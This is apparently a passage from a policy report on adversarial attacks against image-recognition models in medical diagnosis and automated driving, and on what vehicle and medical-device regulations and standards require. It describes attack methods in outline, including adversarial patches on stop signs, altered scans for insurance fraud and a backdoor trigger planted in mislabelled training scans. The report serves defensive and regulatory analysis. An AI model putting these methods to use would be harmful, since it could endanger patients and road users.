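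An insider could also change what a scan shows. University of Pittsburgh researchers did this with mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. The fakes misled both the model and human experts, according to Healthcare IT News' *Diagnostic AI may be vulnerable to cyberattacks, UPMC study shows*, so a radiologist is not always a reliable second check. AuntMinnie's *Novel method aims to stop white-box, black-box attacks on AI diagnosis models* describes researchers who used two kinds of attack: PGD noise and mammograms with tumour tissue inserted or removed. Their ordinary model was already weak, with an AUROC of 0.668, which fell to 0.415 under the PGD attack.

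The motives for an attack are strongest when software is used to decide who gets paid or whether a drug works, and much weaker when a program only advises a radiologist. For payment and drug-trial software, Finlayson and colleagues (2019) recommend a simpler precaution than adversarial training. When the scanner or camera captures an image, it computes and stores a hash, a short code derived from the image, so that an investigator can detect any later change.

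A hash protects against the same attack as training against faint pixel changes, however large the changes are, and with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. Neither defence covers cheating before the image is captured, such as when an eye doctor sticks an adversarial patch on the camera lens or a dermatologist tilts the camera to a chosen angle. The main obstacle to hashing is the state of hospital computing. The 2018 paper notes that US hospitals' switch to a new set of diagnosis codes cost major centres up to $20 million each and took as long as 15 years by some estimates. A clinic that owns its camera could also tamper with it, so an insurer would need some way to trust the device.

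### Recorded attacks

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that advanced adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. None of the later medical studies discussed above reports one against a diagnostic model in clinical use, and Abtahi and colleagues say that their 2026 scenarios are projections, not documented incidents. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in 2023 and found no such attacks in any field.

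A careful fraud would be hard to notice, though. The insurer would have a normal-looking photograph of the right patient's mole and a diagnosis that many dermatologists would accept. Someone would need the original image to discover the change, and the clinic would probably have the only copy.

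## What vehicle regulators and certifiers ask to see

Vehicle regulators mostly want manufacturers to show that their cars drive safely, and let them decide how to train the software. The most important new rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, reports that the forum adopted two instruments on automated driving on 24 June 2026. The two have the same technical requirements but different legal force.

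### Two instruments, one set of requirements

UN Regulation 185 is part of a 1958 agreement among the EU, Japan, South Korea and other places where an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), from the law firm Covington, explains that such a regulation binds a country once it applies the regulation, and that countries in the agreement recognise one another's approvals.

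The other instrument, Global Technical Regulation 26, is a template under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each member is expected to start adopting all or part of the regulation into national law. A member that decides it cannot must give the forum its reasons in writing.

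Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the 1958 agreement's members six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead gave a waiting time of roughly one month.

Both instruments cover systems that do all of the driving under stated conditions, including "Level 3" systems that can hand control back to a person. They do not cover driver assistance, so the sign displays that Wang and colleagues attacked in four production cars would not need approval under Regulation 185.

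### The safety case and the careful human driver

A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, the company's processes for finding and controlling risks over the life of the vehicle. It must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on public roads, present its claims and evidence in a safety case, and monitor its vehicles after sale. According to meeting reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that authorities may still demand audits, demonstrations or more tests.

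The drafters described the global regulation as "performance based and technology neutral", as quoted from the draft by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group. A requirement to use adversarial training would contradict that principle. A guidance document will explain how to apply both instruments. The summary of its May 2026 draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) covers driving performance, simulation, safety cases and reporting, but does not mention adversarial inputs or training against them. The guidance creates no new obligations, and the forum will not vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

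An approval authority could still test for attacks. One European Commission guidance proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let assessors base their own tests on the claims in the safety case. They could run these tests inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the system was designed for, so a test could include a stop sign with a printed patch on it. Another Commission proposal would measure how complete a maker's testing is by its coverage of driving environments, vehicle behaviours, scenario types and traffic rules, but a maker could do well on all four without testing an attack.

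The general requirement that an automated vehicle drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver" may cover some attacks without naming them. Few of the people Ma and colleagues surveyed mistook the team's posters for real signs, so an automated car that braked hard for one would arguably be driving worse than a careful person. But the benchmark is loose. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have each maker explain how it applies the benchmark and would accept different approaches, so a maker could compare its car with a human driver only in ordinary traffic.

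Monitoring after sale might also miss attacks. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have makers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, one of the vehicle's computers. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign to mislead a car never touches those computers. If the sticker caused a crash serious enough to need a tow truck, the maker would probably have to report the crash but might not know the cause.

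At a 2023 meeting of the UN working party that drafted the rules, a representative of the international carmakers' association OICA called "poisoned data" a major issue, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Adversarial training does not protect against poisoned data. The UN experts' list of future topics includes remote assistance, connectivity and changes to the safety case requirements, but not attacks on perception, so the revised safety case requirements are the most likely place for such attacks to be covered. The experts plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

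### American, Chinese and European rules

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which the law requires to be objective and measurable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the global regulation but objects to copying parts of it into US law. It argues that nobody can yet measure the level of a "competent and careful" driver, and that rules about a company's internal processes set no minimum level of safety.

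By this reasoning, a duty to train on adversarial examples would fit US law badly because it would regulate a process. A test would fit much better. A rule could specify a printed patch, a distance and a speed, and require the car to stop at the sign in 19 of 20 runs. But a manufacturer could train against the published patch, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the car might gain little protection against other patches.

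As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force, according to Inside Global Tech. No federal safety rule therefore requires a company to show how its self-driving car responds to adversarial inputs before selling it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes the agency's study of how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs, including automated ones. NHTSA also requires incident reports for automated driving and some driver assistance, and in 2026 it asked for permission to keep collecting them for three more years in a streamlined form.

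China has gone further with its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had told the UN working party in January that the national rules would build on the global draft "with additional and more detailed provisions". Under one such provision, a car whose driver fails to take over from a Level 3 system must be able to change lane and bring itself to a condition of minimum risk. This is more specific than a safety case, but it still regulates how the vehicle behaves rather than how developers train it.

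*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon after the UN adopts it.

### Whether a sticker counts as a cyberattack

An older regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), deals with attackers directly. It makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it, which numbered 58 in 2023. According to the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022), the approval authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system and issues a certificate, then assesses and tests the vehicle type.

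The forum has amended Regulation 155 several times. One amendment, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), improved the explanations and examples of spoofing, in which an attacker imitates a genuine source of information. A poster that a car reads as a speed limit sign is spoofing in the everyday sense, but security engineers more often use the word for forged messages and satellite signals.

ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021, sets out a procedure for this work called threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list what needs protecting, describe how somebody could attack it, rate the harm and difficulty of each attack, and decide how to respond. Adversarial training can be one of the responses.

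A company's cybersecurity and safety teams can easily both overlook sticker attacks. The cybersecurity engineers may look for ways into the car's networks and computers, but a sticker attack doesn't require a break-in. The safety engineers may follow ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by inadequate design when nothing is broken, such as a camera misreading a sign in glare. They may regard deliberate tampering as a security matter. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) similarly argue that neither safety analysis nor security analysis fully covers the failures of neural networks in driving.

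### Voluntary standards for automated driving and AI

The table describes four voluntary documents that a manufacturer can use to build its safety case. The entries for ISO 21448 and UL 4600 follow Pavlitska and colleagues. The entry for ISO/TS 5083 follows the scope statement in the British Standards Institution's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*.

| Document | Subject | What it contains on attacks or robustness |
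|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards without a fault | Weaknesses of sensors and machine learning |
| UL 4600 (2022 edition) | Safety of autonomous vehicles | Adversarial vulnerability, as one of the known problems of neural networks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Robustness, as one of the safety-related properties of a model |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Level 3 and Level 4 driving | An outline of cybersecurity considerations |

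UL 4600, an American standard, comes closest to a requirement on adversarial inputs. It identifies the problem and requires a rigorous justification for every safety claim, so a maker that follows it would presumably have to explain why such inputs do not make its vehicle unsafe. The explanation could rely on adversarial training, but also on maps or a second type of sensor.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the most detailed of the four on machine learning. ISO published it as a Publicly Available Specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. Its introduction states that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and is changing too fast, for the document to set detailed requirements for the process or the product. The document concentrates on how to build an argument for a specific system.

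*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates the binding parts, which are correspondingly general. A manufacturer that claims to conform must define sufficient measures to meet its safety requirements and argue that those measures are effective. Each test of an AI component needs pass/fail criteria.

Specific techniques appear in clause 10.5, "Examples of architectural and development measures for AI systems", and in Annex G, which ISO marks as informative, meaning it contains no requirements. Pavlitska and colleagues mention redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (adding altered copies of training images) among the measures the document recommends. Neither section obliges anyone to use the techniques it names. A maker could conform without adversarial training if its other measures were sufficient, and a maker that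 used it would still have to argue that it worked.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts two safety standards to AI: ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448. Its table of related publications lists both, but not the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

### A stop sign, worked through

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the British Standards Institution's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, in which a network finds road signs in pictures from a car's camera. The example begins with the whole vehicle. Engineers decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles, then use the camera's frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections the car needs to work out what the network must achieve:

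- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one in, presumably, more than 99 per cent of frames. (The printed wording is ambiguous.)
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds. In that time, a camera taking 20 frames a second would record about 119 frames, and the network could miss the sign in six of them. The limit on false alarms would allow one false stop sign every five seconds, so the car has to wait for several detections before it acts.

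Developers cannot easily train a network on distances in metres, so Hawkins combines the three requirements into one score. The network must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs, and the developers must show that this threshold really does satisfy the original three. A second requirement, for robustness, is that the network must keep that score under all of these conditions:

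| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

These levels can combine in 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 ways, and the training data must represent every combination that can occur. The example uses about 52,000 pictures of 43 classes of German road signs, or about 1,200 per class. That averages less than one picture per combination for each class, even before the developers set aside a fifth of the pictures for testing. They fill some of the gaps with artificial fog, glare and rain.

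People who did not develop the network then assemble a separate set of pictures for the final check, with extra examples of the hardest conditions. Fog is a particular problem for this camera, so testers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to find the level at which the network fails. The chosen network's score stays at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

### Why haze does not stand in for an attacker

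All six features in the robustness table are natural conditions or ordinary wear. Hawkins limits the example to errors caused by the network's own shortcomings and does not try to cover all of ISO/PAS 8800, so leaving out attacks is a choice of scope and not necessarily a mistake. But a reader who copied the example would produce a robustness argument that does not address attacks.

Passing the haze test provides little evidence about how a network handles attacks. If a level of 0.5 mixes every pixel equally with white, a black pixel would brighten by about 128 steps, whereas the main CIFAR-10 benchmark lets an attacker change a pixel by at most 8. But, as with random noise, nobody has chosen the direction of each pixel's change to mislead the network.

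The rows for hidden and damaged signs look closer to a sticker attack, because mud or a branch might cover 10 per cent of a sign, just as a sticker might. But unlike mud, which lands at random, the sticker has a pattern that the attacker designed to make the network fail.

Averages can also hide the effect of attacks. Suppose the network detects ordinary stop signs in 96 per cent of frames and patched ones in 30 per cent, and one sign in 10,000 has a patch. Its overall detection rate is then 95.99 per cent, comfortably above the requirement.

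It also matters where in the approach the missed frames fall. The patch in Wu and colleagues' outdoor test hid the stop sign between 8 and 4 metres. At a steady speed, those four metres account for 5 per cent of the frames in an 80-metre approach, so a detector that found the sign in all the other frames would still meet the 95 per cent requirement. Those misses might be harmless, because the car would have detected the sign much earlier. A patch that worked only between 50 and 30 metres would be more dangerous, since it could delay braking.

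### Where security evidence would join

Pavlitska and colleagues' risk assessment, from April 2026, suggests how to bring an attacker into such an argument. They combine the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434 and apply both to the same camera system, so that safety and security engineers begin from one description. In the hazard analysis, misreadings caused by adversarial inputs get the worst rating for controllability, because a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to take over. The threat analysis lists three threats under lack of robustness:

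| Threat | Feasibility | Risk | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker places a specially designed object in the scene | Medium | High | Robust training, detection |
| An attacker adds manipulated pictures to the training data | High | High | Monitoring the integrity of the data |
| A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |

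This research paper is one of the few documents about vehicle standards to recommend adversarial training by name, but it is not binding. Its summary of treatments for high risks also lists sensor fusion and attack detection as alternatives.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, as they acknowledge, and are not based on incident records. Other experts would rate the threats differently. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it easy to insert poisoned pictures, whereas Raff and colleagues call poisoning unrealistic for an average company. Stickers are rated "medium" because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the rating does not reflect the chance that the sticker will work. Wang and colleagues' attacks mostly failed, which would support a lower rating for hiding signs. Ma and colleagues' posters would support a higher rating for faking signs.

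A threat from this analysis could be added to the stop-sign example as another requirement. ISO/PAS 8800 already requires developers to trace each detailed safety requirement to a source, which may be a critical scenario, and a stop sign with a patch on it could be one. The requirement would have to state the size of the patch, the distances and what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge matters here because the example's network starts from the weights of an earlier system for an autonomous truck, and anyone with a copy of those weights could use them to build transfer attacks.

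The maker would then have to argue that adversarial training is effective, as with its other measures. The example's rule about independent testers would work well here. People who did not train the network would design adaptive attacks on the finished version.

The 95 per cent target would be harder to apply here, because Wu and colleagues' detector failed against 15 to 19 per cent of stop-sign patch attacks even after training on them. A maker with a similar network would have to show that repeated detections or a map keep the vehicle within its limit on missed signs.

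The same training could also make the network fail the requirement for ordinary signs. It lowered the mean average precision of Wu and colleagues' detector by 0.023 on a broader task. If a stop-sign network that scored 0.91 lost as much, it would fall to 0.887, below the required 0.90. The example as written has no requirement about attackers to weigh against that loss, so the developers would have to reject the more robust network.

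## What medical device regulators ask to see

Unlike the vehicle regulators, the FDA has named adversarial training in a document about bringing products to market. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance of 7 January 2025, covers what a maker should put in its premarket submission for a device that uses AI. Section XII, on cybersecurity, mentions adversarial training twice, once as a defence against evasion and once against poisoning.

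The mention carries little legal weight. The FDA explains in the same document that "should" means something is recommended but not required, and that a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law. Official guidance is the second of the four levels of recognition, and this document has not fully reached that level because it is still a draft.

### Still a draft in late 2026

In July 2026, the FDA's web page for the document still labelled it "Draft" and "Not for implementation". On 1 October the agency listed the final version among its top priorities for the new fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A year earlier, according to MedTech Dive, the document was on a second list, which the FDA would finish only if it had the resources. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

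The draft's wording could still change. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* reports that the FDA had received 48 submissions when the comment period closed in April 2025. Some commenters asked whether the draft should cover only advanced types of AI. Narrowing it that way would make little difference to image software, which mostly uses deep neural networks. Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, later told MedTech Dive that the agency was working through the comments.

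### What the FDA requests and what it offers as examples

Section XII begins by listing seven threats: data poisoning, model theft or inversion, evasion, data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift. The FDA describes evasion in the usual way, saying that attackers "intentionally craft or modify input samples to deceive models". Some of its other descriptions are looser. For example, it describes overfitting as something an attacker causes on purpose, though it is normally a flaw that arises in training without any attacker.

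After the threats come two lists with different purposes. The first sets out what a submission should include:

- additions to the usual security documents, such as the threat model and the labelling, where AI raises issues of its own
- an explanation of why the maker's security tests suit the risks of the model, with malformed-input testing and penetration testing "at minimum"
- a description of how security works in the situations where people use the device
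- the controls that protect data, such as access limits, encryption and the removal of patients' identities

The second list gives examples of how a maker might control particular threats.

| Threat | Controls that the FDA suggests considering |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | Validating and cleaning data, anomaly detection, hashes, adversarial training |
| Forged data that causes overfitting or bias | Differential privacy (which limits what a model can reveal about any one patient), joint training without sharing data, authentication, watermarks, monitoring |
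| Evasion | Adversarial training, strict checks that inputs match expected patterns |

Adversarial training is only in the second list. The FDA recommends that device makers include penetration testing in their submissions, but a submission can cover everything the agency recommends without mentioning adversarial training.

### Two tests that an adversarial scan can pass

Malformed-input testing, or fuzzing, feeds a program many broken files to see whether it crashes, freezes or leaks data. A tester might send an X-ray file whose header lists 4,000 rows of pixels when the file contains 2,000. An adversarial X-ray is a valid file with ordinary pixel values. In Joel and colleagues' strongest attack, no pixel differed from the original by more than about one brightness step. The program reads the scan normally and returns a wrong diagnosis, which a fuzz test does not record as a fault.

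Penetration testers try to break into the device or the systems around it, which can show whether an intruder could reach stored scans and alter them. The testing would measure how well the model itself resists attack only if the maker also asked the testers to attack the model, and the FDA does not specify this in section XII. It would also reveal little about a dishonest dermatologist who alters a photograph before submitting it, because the dermatologist does not need to break in.

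A network that misclassifies every attacked scan could therefore pass both tests. A network that went through adversarial training and then had the sudden collapse that Pan reproduced could also pass them, and its maker could truthfully claim to have followed the FDA's suggestion.

A strict reviewer could still ask for more than a fuzz test and a penetration test. Those two tests are a minimum, and the maker has to explain why its testing suits the model's risks. The FDA lists evasion among those risks, and a maker with only these two tests would struggle to explain how they cover it. The obvious evidence to add would be results from adversarial attacks on the model. But the FDA lets the maker choose the attack, the perturbation budget and the pass mark, so robust accuracies reported by two companies might not be comparable.

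The FDA also uses the word "robustness" in its advice on validation, where it says makers should assess how the model copes with "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". That most naturally means changes such as a new scanner or a different group of patients. A maker could follow this advice by providing good evidence of robustness to such changes, without any evidence about attacks.

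The other control suggested for evasion, checking that inputs match expected patterns, has much the same limit as fuzzing. It might reject a photograph of a hand sent to a chest X-ray program, but it would probably accept a chest X-ray with faint noise added. Comparing the image's hash with that of the original would reveal the change. The FDA suggests hashes only against poisoning, although Finlayson and colleagues had proposed them in 2019 for images being sent to a finished model. A maker could still use them for this purpose, since authenticity and integrity are among the FDA's general security objectives.

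### Explaining the lost accuracy

The FDA warns that adversarial training may lower a model's accuracy and asks device makers who use it to describe how they manage this, but it sets no limit on how much accuracy a model can lose.

In practice the limit may come from the product's competitors. Most AI devices reach the American market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. An appendix to the draft contains a fictional example, a program that screens heart recordings for "Disease X":

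| | New device | Device already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87% (83 to 89) | 82% (78 to 85) |
| Specificity | 83% (81 to 85) | 81% (79 to 84) |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 56% | 53% |

Suppose adversarial training lowered the new program's sensitivity by 6 points, to 81 per cent. Since 20 per cent of the patients in the example have the disease, the program would miss 12 more cases per 1,000 patients. It would also go from clearly better than its competitor to slightly worse. The comparison has no row for accuracy under attack, so a reviewer would see the drop in sensitivity but would see the improvement under attack only if the maker reported it elsewhere.

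A convincing explanation would give sensitivity, specificity, and accuracy under a named attack, all before and after adversarial training. It would also break the results down by group. The FDA already asks makers to analyse performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment. An analysis by disease could also reveal a loss like the one Han and colleagues found for pneumonia.

The explanation may also go out of date. If somebody publishes a stronger attack after the device is on sale, the maker may want to retrain the model, and changing a cleared device can require a new submission. One way to avoid a new submission is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes planned updates so that the FDA can authorise them together with the device. Continual robust training, in which developers retrain whenever a new attack appears, would be hard to do without such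 a plan. The FDA also encourages makers to monitor performance after sale, but it generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device, and monitoring might miss an altered scan that looks normal.

### Why adversarial training does not fix poisoned data

In the passage on poisoning, the FDA describes adversarial training as "a method used to improve the robustness and security of models". It does not explain how the method would help against poisoned data, and the standard version does not help in the most common cases.

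Adversarial training changes the picture x and trusts the label. Suppose an insider relabels a scan that shows cancer as healthy. If ỹ is the false label, the attack inside the training procedure now solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,\tilde{y}\big)$$

When a scan that shows cancer is mislabelled "healthy", adversarial training searches for faint changes that make the network correctly answer "cancer", then pushes it back towards "healthy". This teaches the network the wrong answer for slight variations of the scan as well as the original, which may entrench the error.

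A backdoor is a more deliberate form of poisoning. An attacker might put a small white square in the corner of 200 scans with tumours and label them healthy, so that the network learns to treat the square as a sign of health. Changing each pixel by one or two brightness steps during training does not remove the square, so the network can still rely on it. Tests on ordinary scans will not reveal the problem, because those scans don't contain the square.

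Adversarial training can plausibly help against data poisoning in one situation, when the attacker leaves the labels correct and makes only faint changes to the training pictures. Training against changes of at least that size makes the network less likely to rely on those patterns. Perhaps the FDA had this situation in mind.

The FDA's other suggestions are better suited to countering poisoning. Authentication shows who supplied the data, and a hash reveals later changes to a file, though not a label that was false from the start. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that an attacker may need only 100 to 500 bad files, which would be 0.7 to 3.3 per cent of the 15,000-patient training set in the Disease X example. A maker that lists adversarial training as its only control against poisoning leaves most of that threat uncontrolled.

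### Section 524B and the current cybersecurity guidance

Some of the FDA's security expectations have the force of law. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Their makers must submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities discovered after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a list of the device's software components.

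The FDA offers section XII of the AI draft to help makers meet these duties. But the statute doesn't mention any training method, and its requirements suit ordinary software better than neural networks. For instance, the component list would show which programming library a network uses, but not whether anyone had trained the network on adversarial examples. A maker can usually fix a flaw in a library by installing a newer version, but fixing a network's weakness to altered scans requires retraining the network and rechecking its diagnostic accuracy.

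The general guidance on these duties is final. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, replaced a version from June 2025. It covers design, labelling and the documents that makers of cyber devices should submit, according to 24x7, a trade magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes it as a "Level 2" guidance, the category for minor changes and technical clarifications, and explains that the FDA issued it to match its new quality management rules. The revision is therefore unlikely to contain a new policy on adversarial examples. The AI draft still refers to the 2023 version, so the FDA will have to update those references before publishing a final text.

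FDA reviewers already seem to be asking about the security of AI devices, although the draft is marked "not for implementation". Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in security questions specific to AI since the draft came out. The law firm says the questions have surprised companies whose products never connect to the internet, including some whose products have only a USB port. This is one firm's impression of its own clients' cases, without a count, but it suggests that the draft can already affect what makers have to prepare.

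The firm's examples of these questions cover data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, but not evasion. This matches Microsoft's 2020 interviews, in which far more organisations worried about poisoning than about adversarial examples.

Hogan Lovells also writes that "FDA recommends adversarial training", followed by nine other measures. The FDA itself gives the method as an example of what makers may "consider". The difference is small, but a company that reads only the law firm's summary could conclude that reviewers expect adversarial training.

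All of this applies only to medical devices. Software that an insurer uses only to process claims is generally not a device under American law, so the FDA's advice on evasion would probably not apply when a clinic alters photographs to get paid. Finlayson and colleagues found the strongest motive for tampering in that case.

### AAMI CR515 and the list of recognised standards

In June 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical equipment, published a 26-page report titled *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (CR515). The report covers threats that arise from data collection through maintenance of the finished device. It leaves out the risks that such devices share with all other medical software.

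CR515 supplements SW96, an AAMI standard on managing security risks, with advice on finding threats, judging the harm to patients and choosing a response for each stage of the product's life. Hogan Lovells counts 15 types of threat in CR515, including poisoning, evasion, extraction of training data, tampering with a model's outputs and compromised software libraries.

A maker of a chest X-ray program, for example, would ask who could alter a scan between the scanner and the program, and what would happen to the patient if the program then missed a collapsed lung.

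The FDA now recognises CR515. Blue Goat Cyber, a security consultancy, dates the database entry to 22 December 2025. Arnett reports in *24x7* that CR515 was one of dozens of new or revised entries in a recognition list that took effect on 19 February 2026. A maker can therefore cite a recognised document on adversarial threats in its submission, which was not possible when the FDA wrote its draft.

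AAMI (2026) calls CR515 a "guidance document", and recognition does not make it a test. Two companies could work through all 15 threats with equal care, and one could decide that evasion needs a defence while the other rated it negligible. A reviewer who saw CR515 cited would learn how each company had thought about attacks, but not how many altered scans would fool its program.

Device makers do not seem to have a recognised test of adversarial robustness to cite. ISO has guidance on applying ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. The guidance treats information security as one of several kinds of risk, alongside unwanted bias and poor data, and does not change the standard's requirements. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the robustness of neural networks, but for AI in general. A maker may use the methods in ISO/IEC 24029-2 and submit the results as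 its own evidence, but without the advantage that a recognised standard gives.

This gap extends beyond the United States. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) is a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which the FDA and its counterparts abroad coordinate their rules. It highlights the main considerations in a product's life rather than covering every step. It also refers makers to internationally recognised standards, but this cannot supply a test that no standard contains.

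### European device rules

The EU has two medical device regulations, a general one and one for tests on bodily samples such as tissue. Both require makers to develop software according to the state of the art and to manage its risks, including those to information security. Makers must also specify the security measures needed to run the software, including protection against unauthorised access. Neither regulation mentions adversarial training.

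A notified body must approve the maker's evidence before most diagnostic software can go on sale in the EU. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, appointed by EU governments. Because the legal test is the state of the art, an assessor can reasonably ask how well a program withstands attacks that researchers have described for years, but the law does not specify what answer is acceptable.

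In *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) searched official documents from the EU and international organisations in April and May 2025 for rules that apply to AI for image-based diagnosis. They found almost nothing specific to images. EU law requires these products, like other medical AI, to be accurate, robust and secure, and makers must monitor them after sale, but the explicit robustness requirement, in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, does not yet apply to these devices. At the international level, they found only recommendations on robustness.

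The researchers criticise the EU's framework because it permits "a wide range of compliant technical measures that vary in effectiveness". Someone who wants regulators to judge results would accept that range, as long as somebody measures the effectiveness. Their other complaint, that "robustness" means different things in different fields, is harder to answer. One manufacturer could demonstrate robustness with blurred and noisy scans and another with adversarial ones, and both could claim to have met the same requirement.

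Parchmann and colleagues illustrate the danger with a network that detected COVID-19 pneumonia in chest X-rays. An attack cut its accuracy from 96.51 to 10.13 per cent, and the network diagnosed pneumonia in a healthy image with 99.94 per cent confidence. They conclude that regulation cannot currently guarantee enough protection against malicious changes to data, and they call for binding international rules on security. Such rules would not be enough on their own, since the researchers also say that attacks and defences keep changing.

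Like penetration testing, the EU's rules on unauthorised access do not cover a clinic that alters its own photographs, because the clinic is allowed to open the files.

Makers also have to work out how the device regulations and the AI Act apply together. MDCG 2025-6 is a non-binding Q&A on this from the EU's AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national device authorities. The two laws let a maker combine its evidence in one technical file, which a notified body can assess for both. An attack test run for the AI Act could therefore also support the maker's security claims under the device rules.

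### The British commission

Britain is still deciding what its rules should be. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, published by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) on 10 September 2026, contains recommendations for a future framework. Its three chapters are on regulation over a product's life, responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency; none has robustness or security in its title.

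In the foreword, the commission's chairs, both doctors, write that people want AI in healthcare, but with fairness, clear accountability and human oversight. They want regulation to keep out products that are "unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready". A diagnostic program that fails under an attack that takes little effort might fit that description, but a recommendation to government doesn't oblige the program's maker to do anything.

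### What public summaries reveal

Hospitals and patients see much less than the regulator does. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it authorises. Under the 2025 draft, the summary for an AI device should state that the device uses AI, explain what the AI does, name the class of model, and describe the data, the statistical confidence of the results and any plans for updates. Makers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which could easily include details of how they trained the model.

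The FDA also suggests an optional model card, a short standard description of a model that makers can include. Its sample card mentions cybersecurity once, in a list of example risks with side effects, privacy and bias, and also has a line for "proactive approaches to address vulnerabilities". In the fictional summary for the Disease X program, the maker gives the sensitivity to the nearest percentage point and lists the ages and races of the patients in the training data. The maker reports only two things about security, that it carried out testing and that it submitted the documents FDA guidance recommends. A reader could not tell from this whether the maker had ever run an adversarial attack on the program.

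A maker that used adversarial training would gain little from such a summary, because the public would see any loss of sensitivity but probably not the improved resistance to attack. Makers also have reason to be cautious about publishing more, such as the class of model and the name of any public network it started from. The sample card invites them to give both, but these details would help an attacker build a substitute model for a transfer attack.

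The sample card has a line for "known biases or failure modes", where a maker could report accuracy under a stated attack without describing its defences. Until makers do that, hospitals have to ask them for the figure. Arnett expects the recognition of CR515 to give hospitals another document to raise with suppliers when buying equipment or arranging support for it.

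## What general AI security laws and standards require

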